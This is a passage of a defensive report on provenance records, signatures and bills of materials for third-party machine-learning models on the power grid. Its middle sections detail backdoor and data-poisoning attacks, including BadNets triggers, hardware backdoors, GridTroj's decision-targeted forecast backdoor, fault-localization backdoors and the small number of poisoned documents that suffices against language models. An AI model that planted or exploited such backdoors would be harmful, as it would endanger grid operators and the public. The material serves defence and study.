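# Provenance Records and Registry Protection for Machine-Learning Models in Critical Infrastructure

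## What has to be trusted before a model runs on the grid

A provenance record for a machine-learning model lists the data, code, people and steps that produced it. A model registry is the system in which an organisation stores its models, with their versions, descriptions and approval status. Both ideas come from software engineering, where companies have long tracked who built a program and from which source code. Tracking is harder in machine learning because most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that a training program computed from data, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. An engineer can often spot a wrong relay setting by looking at it, but can't spot a wrong weight that way in a file of ten million.

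Electricity companies already depend on such files. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting from Utility Dive, says utilities use deep learning (many-layered neural networks) for jobs including load and weather forecasting, vegetation management and demand response. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations. Some of them may find that hard. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is one person's judgement about systems the utilities run themselves, and it is harder still to reconstruct how somebody else made a system.

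*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, released on 3 December 2025, is official guidance for owners and operators of all kinds of critical infrastructure. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre wrote the guidance in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but the agencies say operators may also apply it to older statistical methods.

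### The example: a day-ahead forecast for distribution feeders

A utility might hire a vendor to supply a model that forecasts, each afternoon, the next day's solar output and load on its distribution feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to streets and businesses. The utility needs both forecasts because rooftop panels push power into a feeder while customers draw it out. The vendor downloads a public forecasting model that another organisation has trained on a large collection of time series, trains it further on the utility's meter readings and local weather records, and delivers a quantised version. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for instance 8 bits each instead of 32, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. For each quantity on each feeder, the model outputs 96 values a day, one per quarter-hour.

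The utility now operates a third-party model, one that somebody else trained wholly or partly. CISA distinguishes between buying an AI system, building one in house and working with a vendor to customise an existing one. This purchase falls into the third category. A shortage of specialists may be one reason to buy. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the grid for about 90% of the state's load, has historically hired for power-systems experience, and it acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that few of its staff are ready to develop machine-learning applications.

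### What the vendor delivers

A model artifact is everything the maker ships to make a model run, and here it has four parts. The weights come in one or more large files. A configuration file fixes the model's structure, the inputs it takes and the 96 steps it forecasts. Preprocessing code lines up meter and weather readings by quarter-hour, fills gaps and rescales the numbers. The metadata includes the version, licence and training period. Language models need other parts, such as a tokenizer, which cuts text into units. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) cites ModelPack, a packaging format that specifies how to lay out models, tokenizers and metadata for distribution.

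The small files deserve as much suspicion as the big one. Forecasting models commonly work on rescaled numbers and convert back at the end:

load = average + spread × model output

Suppose a feeder averages 3.2 megawatts with a spread of 0.8, and the model outputs 1.5 for one evening quarter-hour. The forecast is 3.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.4 megawatts. Somebody who changes the spread to 0.4 in the configuration file lowers the forecast to 3.8 megawatts without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses this kind of gap. The paper examines a common practice in which publishers sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and people keep changing templates and metadata afterwards. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have stopped the paper's attack.

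An artifact also depends on things that are not delivered with it. *Sentry* (2025) counts datasets, algorithms and machine-learning frameworks (the software libraries that train and run models) as supply-chain artifacts, along with models. Even a weights file with no faults runs on whatever version of the framework the utility has installed.

### Who handles the model on the way

The chain starts with data suppliers, including the weather service, the company that collects the meter readings, and whoever published the time series used to train the public base model. The base model's trainer chose the training set and wrote or borrowed the training code. The vendor adapted the base model and quantised the result. An integrator, the contractor who connects new software to existing control systems, installs the model and builds the link to the live weather feed. The utility, which also supplied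 the meter data, then runs the model but sees very little of the work done in between.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats the creators of base models and the organisations that fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job) as separate parties to trust, and argues that traditional software signing works poorly for this arrangement. Fine-tuning may change only some of the weights, so a vendor that fine-tunes a model can deliver it under its own name without having computed most of the weights or being able to explain them.

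Chains like this already exist in the power sector. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is developing GridSearch, a system that looks for places where data centres and other large loads could connect to the grid at lower cost. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that GridSearch uses a base model from an open-source project at LF Energy, with major contributions from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec, Stony Brook University, Argonne National Laboratory and Brookhaven itself. Amazon's cloud division supplies computing infrastructure. According to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Brookhaven's grid models are trained on voltages, power and frequency across a wide range of conditions. A utility that bought a product built on this work would be relying on half a dozen organisations, in addition to any suppliers of data.

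Most handovers in the chain are downloads. Public hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle store and distribute models and datasets, and the vendor in the example downloaded its base model from one of them. The utility has a contract with the vendor but probably has no agreement with the hub or the base model's trainer.

### Where machine learning sits on the grid

Engineers often draw an industrial network as a stack of layers called the Purdue model, with physical equipment at the bottom and office computers at the top. CISA sorts applications of AI by these layers, as the table shows in shortened form.

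| Purdue level | What is there | Example of an AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying the data on which predictive models train |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pretrained models that spot anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
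| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (stores of past measurements), operations support | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Company IT | Workflow, threat detection, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5. The feeder forecast would be around Level 3, and so would two tools that ERCOT built for itself. One forecasts the charge left in grid batteries, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads. Both update hourly and look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each tool averages the results of seven kinds of model and has a separate neural network for some extreme weather conditions. At lower levels, *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine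 Learning in Power System Protection*, from the PES PSRC committee of power engineers, lists neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults among its emerging applications. These faults, such as a line fallen on dry ground, may draw too little current to trip ordinary protection. In planning, ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for grid connections, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026).

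The level also affects which rules apply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability and security standards for the bulk power system, including critical-infrastructure standards that ERCOT must follow. ERCOT thinks NERC may need to revise some definitions in those standards before the systems they protect can properly run in the cloud, where heavy machine-learning work is usually done.

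How a model's output is used matters more than its level. An advisory model informs a person, who decides, while an acting model changes the state of equipment, perhaps faster than anyone could intervene. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes acting models, including software that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings to reduce demand. RAND's researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe and found that this load reduction more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. They also warned of erratic decisions in emergencies that the training data barely covered, which is when a grid can least tolerate them.

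A model can easily cross this boundary without anyone noticing. In the example, a planner reads the 96 values and decides how to schedule a battery. A year later, somebody connects the forecast directly to the battery's scheduling software. The model is unchanged, but its output now controls equipment directly. ERCOT similarly notes that data nobody had considered sensitive may need stronger protection once an application feeds critical operational decisions.

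### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it with a cryptographic hash function, a public calculation that reads every bit of the file. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one letter or 40 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file changes, on average, half the bits of the digest. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by a single bit in standard text encoding, but the digest of a one-byte file containing "b" begins 3e23e816, while the digest for "c" begins 2e7d2c03. Nobody has a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a match is very strong evidence that two copies are identical. A mismatch shows that the copies differ but not how much the difference matters, because a trivial change alters the digest as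 thoroughly as a serious one. In a weight of 0.5 stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit moves the value by about 0.00000006, which no planner would notice, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸ and would probably wreck the forecast.

A digest is useful only if the utility receives the right one, and an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can also replace the digest printed beside it. Digital signatures address this with a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. With Sigstore, an open-source signing framework, the signer's software hashes the content to a short digest and then signs the digest, as *Sentry* explains. The utility computes the digest of the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If one bit of the file has changed since signing,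 the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but the signer could be a thief who stole the key or an honest vendor who did not know what was in the base model.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Before the forecasting model goes live, the utility has to establish whether the file is the one the maker released, whether the maker built it from what the maker claims, and whether it behaves safely, meaning that it does not contribute to physical harm to people or property.

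Digests and signatures can verify a model file, within limits. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that Sigstore's public log of signing events records who signed an artifact but not which registry distributed it. The same signed file uploaded to two registries carries identical signatures. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines another limit, which comes from quantisation. If the vendor signs the full-precision model and the utility runs the 8-bit version, the signature covers a different file from the one in use.

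The provenance record describes how the maker built the model and is backed by attestations, which are signed statements from named parties about particular steps. A valid signature on the finished file cannot replace this evidence. If the vendor's engineer unknowingly downloads a tampered copy of the base model, fine-tunes it and signs the result, every signature check at the utility will still pass. In *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of openly available models, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe two dangers. An attacker may swap a model for a malicious one, or the maker may train it on poisoned or restricted data. A signature on the final file lets the utility detect a swap made after signing, but not a problem with the training data.

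A model can have a complete and accurate provenance record and still forecast badly. Suppose the example model was trained on meter records that end two years ago, when a feeder had 2 megawatts of rooftop solar, and the feeder now has 5. The provenance record gives the training dates correctly, but the midday forecast is far too low. Bad live data can do similar damage without any tampering. ERCOT traced most of the price anomalies it analysed in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to the program that dispatches generators, and some such problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

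Evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from testing and monitoring, and it cannot establish where the file came from. A 30-day trial of the forecast produces 2,880 quarter-hour values for each series. If nearly all of them are close to the measured values, the utility has learned how the model handles that month's weather and demand. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered only by a chosen pattern in the input, could still go undetected throughout the trial. And if nobody took a digest of the file tested in March, the utility cannot confirm that the same file was installed in the control room in April.

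## Identify how a third-party model could harm grid operation

A forecasting model can harm grid operation through the decisions that people and software base on its output, since it cannot itself open a breaker or move a transformer tap. If the feeder forecast predicts a sunny day and thick cloud arrives instead, a battery scheduled to charge from midday solar may be half empty when the evening peak begins, and the utility has to buy power when it is most expensive. Ordinary forecasting errors already cause this occasionally. An attacker would want the error to occur on a chosen day but not during the utility's 30-day trial, which a backdoor can in principle achieve.

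### The origin of the idea

The idea goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who began with a network that reads handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with one or more bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where ordinary images are always dark, and gave the copies false labels. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. The trained network misread more than 99% of the marked digits as intended. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained honestly, so a buyer testing both on clean images would have found the tampered one slightly more accurate.

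The same method worked on road signs. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried the trigger, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues more closely resembles the utility's purchase. A user downloads the tampered American sign network and retrains it on clean images of Swedish signs, much as the vendor in the running example fine-tunes a public forecasting model. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a network retrained from an untampered original. With the sticker present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The user retrained only the last layers, a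 common shortcut. Retraining every weight might weaken an inherited backdoor further, but the experiment did not measure this.

### Where an attacker can alter a model

The table lists five points at which somebody could alter the feeder model, with the access that each requires.

| Point of alteration | What the attacker changes | Access required | Who might have it in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
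| Training data | Past readings, added or edited | Write access to any source that feeds the training set | The meter-data company, the weather service, a publisher of public time series |
| Training code | The training procedure or its settings | Ability to edit the code or run the training job | An engineer at the vendor, or an intruder on its computers |
| Base model | The weights from which the vendor starts | Ability to train and publish the base model, or to replace it on the hub | The base model's trainer, or a thief of its hub account |
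| Weights after training | Selected numbers in the finished file | Write access to the file and knowledge of the model's structure | The vendor, the integrator, an intruder in the model registry |
| Specialised hardware | The chip that runs the model, plus a few weights | Access to the weights and to the chip's design or manufacture | The supplier of a custom accelerator |

Editing training data requires the least access to the model, and it is easier in one respect when the target is a forecasting model. To poison an image classifier in the way described above, an attacker has to change both the picture and its label. A forecasting model has no separate labels because it learns to predict later readings from earlier ones, so an attacker who can edit a stretch of meter history can change both the inputs and the correct answers.

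An attacker who controls the training procedure has more freedom. Gu and colleagues let their attacker change settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step, or even set the weights by hand. The training data could then be clean, so auditing it would not reveal the attack.

They also showed that a small edit to existing weights can strengthen the attack. In the tampered sign network, they found three groups of neurons (the units that make up a network) that responded only to the trigger. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 and repeated the Swedish retraining. Accuracy dropped from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. A signature exposes such an edit only if it was made beforehand, because a later one covers the edited file. An attacker with write access might instead hide malicious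 code in the model file, but that attacks the computer that loads the model rather than the forecast.

Custom hardware is probably the hardest of the five to reach. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attack alters the model's weights so that no more than three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger. A small circuit hidden in the chip detects that response and overrides the model's answer. On a chip without the circuit, the model answers correctly even when the trigger is present, so testing the model file alone misses the attack. The attack succeeded every time on three standard image collections, and the circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

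The attacker in *HAMLOCK* needs the model's weights and access to the chip's design house, its factory or the software that configures it. Amgain and colleagues limit their claims to custom accelerators and exclude ordinary processors and graphics cards. They acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep-learning accelerators. They call the hidden circuit undetectable but support this only by argument, because they judged hardware tests impractical and did not run any. The attack poses little risk to the utility if it runs its feeder forecast on an ordinary server. A small anomaly detector on a custom chip inside a field controller would be a more plausible target.

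### Backdoors and false live inputs

An attacker can also feed a model false data without altering the model itself. Attacks on forecasting models originally worked this way, according to *BadTime* (2025). In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to forecast Switzerland's load a day ahead, with an average error of 1.58%. They then changed only the temperature forecasts that the network takes from an outside service. A change of one degree Fahrenheit moved the load forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours. Switzerland's load is typically between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

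They then simulated the consequences on a small test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could shift temperatures by five degrees forced the operator to cut load on more than 100 of 122 days. The operator never had to cut load when the temperatures were unaltered.

Nobody had tampered with the Swiss model, so neither a provenance record nor a signature would have exposed the attack. Gu and colleagues compare weaknesses of this sort to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas someone has to plant a backdoor. That person chooses the pattern and the response in advance and trains the model to connect them. An attacker who can only alter live inputs has to search for a change that makes this particular model produce a wrong output.

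The remedies also differ. Replacing the model with a clean one removes a backdoor but does not secure an exposed weather feed. Protecting the feed helps against both, because a backdoor stays dormant until it receives its trigger, which an attacker could send through the feed.

### GridTroj, a backdoor aimed at grid decisions

*BACKTIME* (2024) was the first work on backdoor attacks against forecasting models, according to *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defences. When the trigger appears in the recent history, the model inserts a pattern chosen by the attacker into its forecast. *BadTime* extended the approach to longer forecasts. Both attacks trained the model to match a simple preset pattern as closely as possible, without accounting for what a grid operator would do with the forecast.

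*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack called GridTroj. It first estimates the hours at which a wrong forecast would most damage the network's operating plan. It then searches past records for profiles that would lead to bad decisions at those hours, and adjusts them within physical limits. Finally, it trains the model to output such a profile when a trigger is present and to forecast normally otherwise. Because the false forecast is based on past records, it looks much like a day that really happened.

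The test setup is similar to the running example. The model reads one, three or seven days of quarter-hourly data and forecasts the next 96 steps. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan, uses the forecast to decide how to run the feeder. The researchers then applied those decisions to the conditions actually recorded and compared the outcome with the best plan possible with perfect foresight.

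They did this for three operating tasks. Volt-var control adjusts transformer taps, capacitors and similar equipment to keep voltage within limits and reduce losses. Economic dispatch schedules batteries and grid purchases at the lowest cost. The third and most complex task combines the two and adds electric vehicle charging. Each task ran on four standard IEEE test feeders, with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses, and each pairing of task and feeder averaged 200 scenarios.

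The main measure is the gap, which is how much worse the outcome is than the optimum, as a fraction of the optimum. The researchers also recorded how often voltage left the range from 95% to 105% of nominal, the forecasting error on clean inputs, and the damage caused per unit of forecast distortion. The averages over the four feeders were as follows.

| Task | Gap, clean model | Gap, GridTroj | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, GridTroj |
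|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt-var control | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.124% | 0.795% |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.066% | 0.278% |
| Combined task with vehicle charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.142% | 0.483% |

Economic dispatch is the easiest row to convert into money. If the best possible plan for a day costs $10,000, the clean forecast leads to a cost of about $10,130 and the triggered forecast to about $11,850. The volt-var figure of 0.873 is much larger, but it combines energy losses with penalties for bad voltage, so it can't be converted into dollars. Voltage violations in that task rose roughly sixfold but stayed below 1%. The damage also varied between feeders, with a volt-var gap of 1.232 on the 33-bus feeder and 0.454 on the 123-bus feeder.

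Focusing on decisions made the attack more damaging. On the volt-var task, *BACKTIME* reached a gap of 0.462 and *BadTime* 0.599. Removing the part of GridTroj that chooses a damaging target reduced its gap from 0.873 to 0.522. GridTroj also caused a larger loss than *BACKTIME* while distorting the forecast less. A utility that monitors only the size of forecasting errors could therefore underestimate the harm from a small error at a critical hour.

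An attack on live inputs, tested for comparison with GridTroj, produced a volt-var gap of 0.289. The comparison is limited because the live-input attack ran against an older type of forecasting model, while GridTroj's main results come from PatchTST, a more modern one. The better forecasters were more vulnerable, and GridTroj was most efficient with PatchTST.

In one worked case, on the 33-bus feeder with vehicle charging, the triggered model overestimated solar output, so the battery did not charge enough in advance. The network bought power at peak prices, and many vehicles had their charging cut or interrupted. The transformer tap and capacitor settings were the same as they would have been with a good forecast. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not reduce vehicle charging in real time, the solver reported that no plan satisfied all the limits. They describe this as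 a severe security failure, though a real operator would have emergency measures that the simulation leaves out.

On clean inputs, the backdoored model was hard to distinguish from a clean one. Its mean absolute error on the 33-bus feeder was 0.172 in the study's rescaled units, against 0.163 for the clean model. The relative difference was largest on the 13-bus feeder, at about 16% (0.051 against 0.044). A utility might notice a 16% difference if it had a clean version of the same model for comparison, but it normally has only the file it bought.

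The researchers then trained two anomaly detectors, USAD and FCVAE, on clean data and scored them by AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The detectors reached 0.504 and 0.505 on GridTroj's data, compared with 0.660 and 0.728 on *BACKTIME*'s. Some of the older attacks' patterns were recognizably false, such as solar output at night. Both detectors look for anomalies in time series, and neither inspects a model's weights. The result is therefore a warning about data screening, and a test of the model itself might still find the backdoor.

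### How much access GridTroj needs

GridTroj's attacker has to plant the backdoor, perhaps a year before the attack, and then get the trigger into the readings that the utility feeds to the model on the chosen day. Chen, Xie and colleagues point out that consumers and outside vendors operate more and more solar panels, batteries and chargers, and that a compromised device or data link could carry the trigger. The attack worked best when it altered three of the seven variables in the data, with a gap of 0.278, but altering only one still produced a gap of 0.224. A single compromised data supplier might therefore be enough.

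Requiring a second intrusion makes the attack less likely and gives the utility another chance to stop it. An attacker might avoid the second intrusion by choosing a naturally occurring trigger, such as a rare run of weather. Gu and colleagues' definition would allow this, because it lets a trigger be any property of the input. However, the attacker would lose control over the date of the attack, and GridTroj does not test such triggers.

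The paper is less convincing about what the attacker knows. It describes a black-box attacker, who sees the inputs and outputs of the forecasting model and the optimiser but knows nothing about the model's structure, settings or training. Yet the method alternates between training the forecasting model and training the trigger generator. It also uses a clean model's attention weights, internal numbers that measure how strongly each part of the history affects the forecast, to place the trigger. An attacker would need access to the utility's model itself to do this to it.

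The claim makes more sense if the attacker designs the triggers with a surrogate forecasting model, as in *BACKTIME*. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a related attack, uses "black-box" to describe an attacker who controls the training data but does not know what kind of model someone will later train on it. Chen, Xie and colleagues mention uploading poisoned data as one route, but their training procedure produces a finished backdoored model along with the data. Their results therefore best fit a malicious vendor or base-model trainer, and are weaker evidence about an outsider who can only poison a public dataset.

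The simulation also passes each forecast directly to an optimiser, whereas in the example a planner reads the 96 values first. The planner might question a sunny forecast when every weather service predicts rain, but would have less reason to question a plausible sunny profile in changeable weather. There would be no planner's check if the forecast controlled the battery directly.

### Backdoors in fault location

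The GridTroj paper's claim to identify the backdoor threat in power-system operation "for the first time" is too broad. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022) demonstrated such a threat four years earlier and made much the same claim, but GridTroj does not cite it. GridTroj's narrower claim, to be the first unified backdoor attack on forecast-driven operation of distribution networks, is easier to defend, although the paper acknowledges an earlier poisoning method with a similar aim that worked on a simple linear model.

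Bai and colleagues attacked models that identify which line has a fault so that the operator can isolate it and send a crew. They simulated a 68-bus transmission system and produced 1,642 samples, using four-fifths for training. Each sample represented either a fault at one of 86 locations or normal operation. The attacker added a trigger to some training samples and relabelled them so that the model would report location 1 whenever the trigger appeared. The altered measurements had to obey the power-flow equations, stay within equipment limits and pass the usual check for bad data. In most experiments, the trigger changed only one number in the input.

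With 10% of the training set poisoned (about 131 samples), the attack succeeded more than 98.4% of the time on average against each of three types of model. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points for a simple neural network, 1.81 for a convolutional one and 9.31 for a support vector machine, an older technique. An operator might well notice the 9.31-point drop. The attacker also needed to be able to change fault labels, which in a utility come from people and systems other than the sensors.

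Jean and Kuniyilh moved the attack to the 123-bus distribution feeder in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint from May 2026. They simulated overvoltages and voltage drops at every bus and trained a model that matches the state of the feeder to a written description of the fault. In one experiment, the trigger made the model report real faults as normal operation. This could be worse than sending a crew to the wrong place, because nobody would go out.

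On clean data, the backdoored model had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the clean model. Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack works with 10% of the data poisoned and grows stronger with more, but they show this mainly as falling curves and give no overall success rate. Their attacker has considerable access, including some compromised points on the feeder, partial knowledge of the model and some part in its training. The clean model's 13% error rate also makes it a doubtful stand-in for one that an operator would rely on.

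All three power-system studies used simulated feeders or grids, and none reports a confirmed case of a backdoored model on a working grid. They show that the attack is technically possible under the access they assume, but they give no basis for estimating how often anyone attempts it.

### How few poisoned examples may be enough

An attacker may need to corrupt far less than ten percent of a training set, which would make the attack harder to notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

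The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. A utility that fine-tunes a language model for office work therefore may not weaken such an attack by adding more clean data.

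Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and more complicated ones might take more poisoned documents. They did not check whether the backdoors survive the safety training that commercial language models go through before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the one backdoor they tracked.

Whether the result carries over to forecasting models is an open question, since the experiments covered only language models. Training examples are also counted differently. Two years of quarter-hour readings make 70,080 values for one series, which a training program commonly cuts into overlapping examples, each with, say, 96 values of history and 96 to predict. If the program moves forward one value at a time, a doctored four-hour stretch appears in as many as 207 examples. These are not equivalent to 207 separate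 documents, because many would contain only part of the trigger or part of the false target, and they would be near-copies of one another.

The public base model is the most comparable to language models, because its trainer gathered a very large collection of series from many publishers. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a vendor's assurance that 99.9% of the data came from trusted sources should not reassure a utility much. In a collection of a billion readings, the other 0.1% is a million readings, and the utility would need to know who supplied them.

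## Record where the data, code and weights came from

A vendor can name the people behind its training data only if somebody wrote the names down as the data came in, and the same is true of the rest of a model's history. A year after delivery, the engineer who downloaded the base model may have left, the hub may offer a newer file under the same name, and the utility may have corrected thousands of meter readings. So the provenance record has to be written as the work happens. Each entry needs an identifier for one exact version and the name of a person or system that had access to the facts recorded.

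### Follow the order of the work

A usable entry for a dataset gives its source, the period it covers, the date of extraction and a digest of the extracted file. "Two years of meter readings" is not enough to identify a dataset, because utilities estimate missing readings and later replace the estimates with actual readings, so the same query can return different numbers in March and in June. The utility's metering department can vouch for its own readings and the weather service for its archive, but the vendor can vouch only for what it received from them.

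Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because they find it too hard and expensive to collect and label enough data themselves. This exposes them to supply-chain attacks. EPRI, a non-profit energy research institute, gave the power industry a similar warning in March 2023, arguing that somebody must manage the provenance of training data from vendor to end user. EPRI was writing about software for security teams, but a feeder-forecasting model has the same weakness.

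NSA wrote the official guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to keep the history of their data in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. The original data should be signed, and anyone who edits it later should sign the revision. Organisations should check outside data before taking it in and sign it on arrival.

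During cleaning, the vendor deliberately changes the data. It might fill short gaps by interpolation, or convert local time to UTC so that clock changes don't create a missing or doubled hour. It might also delete readings that look wrong, and these deletions deserve a close look. On a feeder that averages 3.2 megawatts with a standard deviation of 0.8, a filter that drops everything more than three standard deviations from the average would delete all readings above 5.6 megawatts. Those may include the coldest evening of the year, when an accurate load forecast matters most. The entry should give the version of the cleaning code, digests of the data before and after cleaning, and the number of readings each step changed. The vendor's data engineer can vouch for the entry.

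The vendor should record the digest of the base model file it downloaded, along with the hub, the date and the hub's revision identifier. A name and version number are not enough, because a publisher can replace the file they refer to. Only the base model's trainer can vouch for the data and code used to make it. If the trainer has published a statement about them, the vendor should attach it under the trainer's name and not repeat it as its own.

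Training code is easier to identify because Git, the usual version-control software, computes a digest called a commit identifier for each saved state. Vouching for the code has become harder now that AI agents write much of it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a commit shows what changed but not which AI model or tools made the change. They work for JFrog, which sells software supply-chain tools. They propose a signed record that links each agent session to the code it produced, but they do not report any use of it in practice. A vendor can already take the simpler step of naming a human reviewer for every change to the training code.

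The next item to record is the software environment. Vendors often package the operating system files and libraries in a container image, which has its own digest. The image doesn't include the graphics driver or the hardware, so the entry has to list them separately. Training settings include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the random seed and the dates that separate training data from test data. A log from the training platform is better evidence of these settings than a list an engineer typed in afterwards.

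An evaluation entry needs the digest and dates of the test data, the error measure and the results. The test period should come after the training period, or the model may have been trained on the answers. The vendor has an interest in a good score, but the utility can calculate its own during the trial. The last entry is the approval, with the approver's name, the date, the digest of the approved artifact and the permitted use. If the approver has allowed the forecast only as advice to a planner, the entry should state that limit.

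### What a list of contents can do

The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the oldest of the common formats. It is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. Publishers usually write it for human readers and put it on the web page beside the model. No standards body specifies its contents. A card typically names datasets without giving their digests, and a publisher can replace the weights and forget to update the card.

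An AI bill of materials puts similar information into fields that software can read. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first used to inventory ordinary software. CycloneDX added machine-learning fields in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0 (2024). A bill of materials is most useful when a problem is found outside the utility. If a hub announces that a base model contains a backdoor, the utility can search its bills for that model's digest and find everything built on it.

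The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what a software bill of materials for AI should contain in guidelines of 12 May 2026. The guidelines develop an outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), which Germany's information-security office published on the group's behalf. The elements fall into seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A dataset entry should include a digest, the data's origin and the steps taken to collect and process it. A model entry should include a digest, a licence and the earlier model from which the producer fine-tuned it. The guidelines also list the bill's author separately from the model's producer, so the utility can tell when a reseller is describing somebody else's work.

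For the feeder model, the guidelines lack separate elements for approvals, the extraction date of a dataset and the version of the training code. Their examples of performance figures include uptime and latency but not forecasting accuracy. The working group considered an element for how much a system may decide on its own but left it out, although it acknowledged that the element would help people judge the damage from a compromise. The utility therefore has to add its own element to record whether the model advises a planner or controls a battery.

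The G7 elements are voluntary. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cyber agency, ANSSI, says it expects them to change as AI develops. They supplement a general list for all software. CISA published the current version of that list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July with agencies from other countries. It replaced a US list from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

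Even a complete bill of materials doesn't prove how the vendor trained the model. Suppose it lists the base model, the meter data and the finished weights, each with a correct digest. The vendor could still have trained the weights on other data and listed the meter data anyway. To rule this out, the utility needs evidence from the training run itself.

### Evidence from the training run

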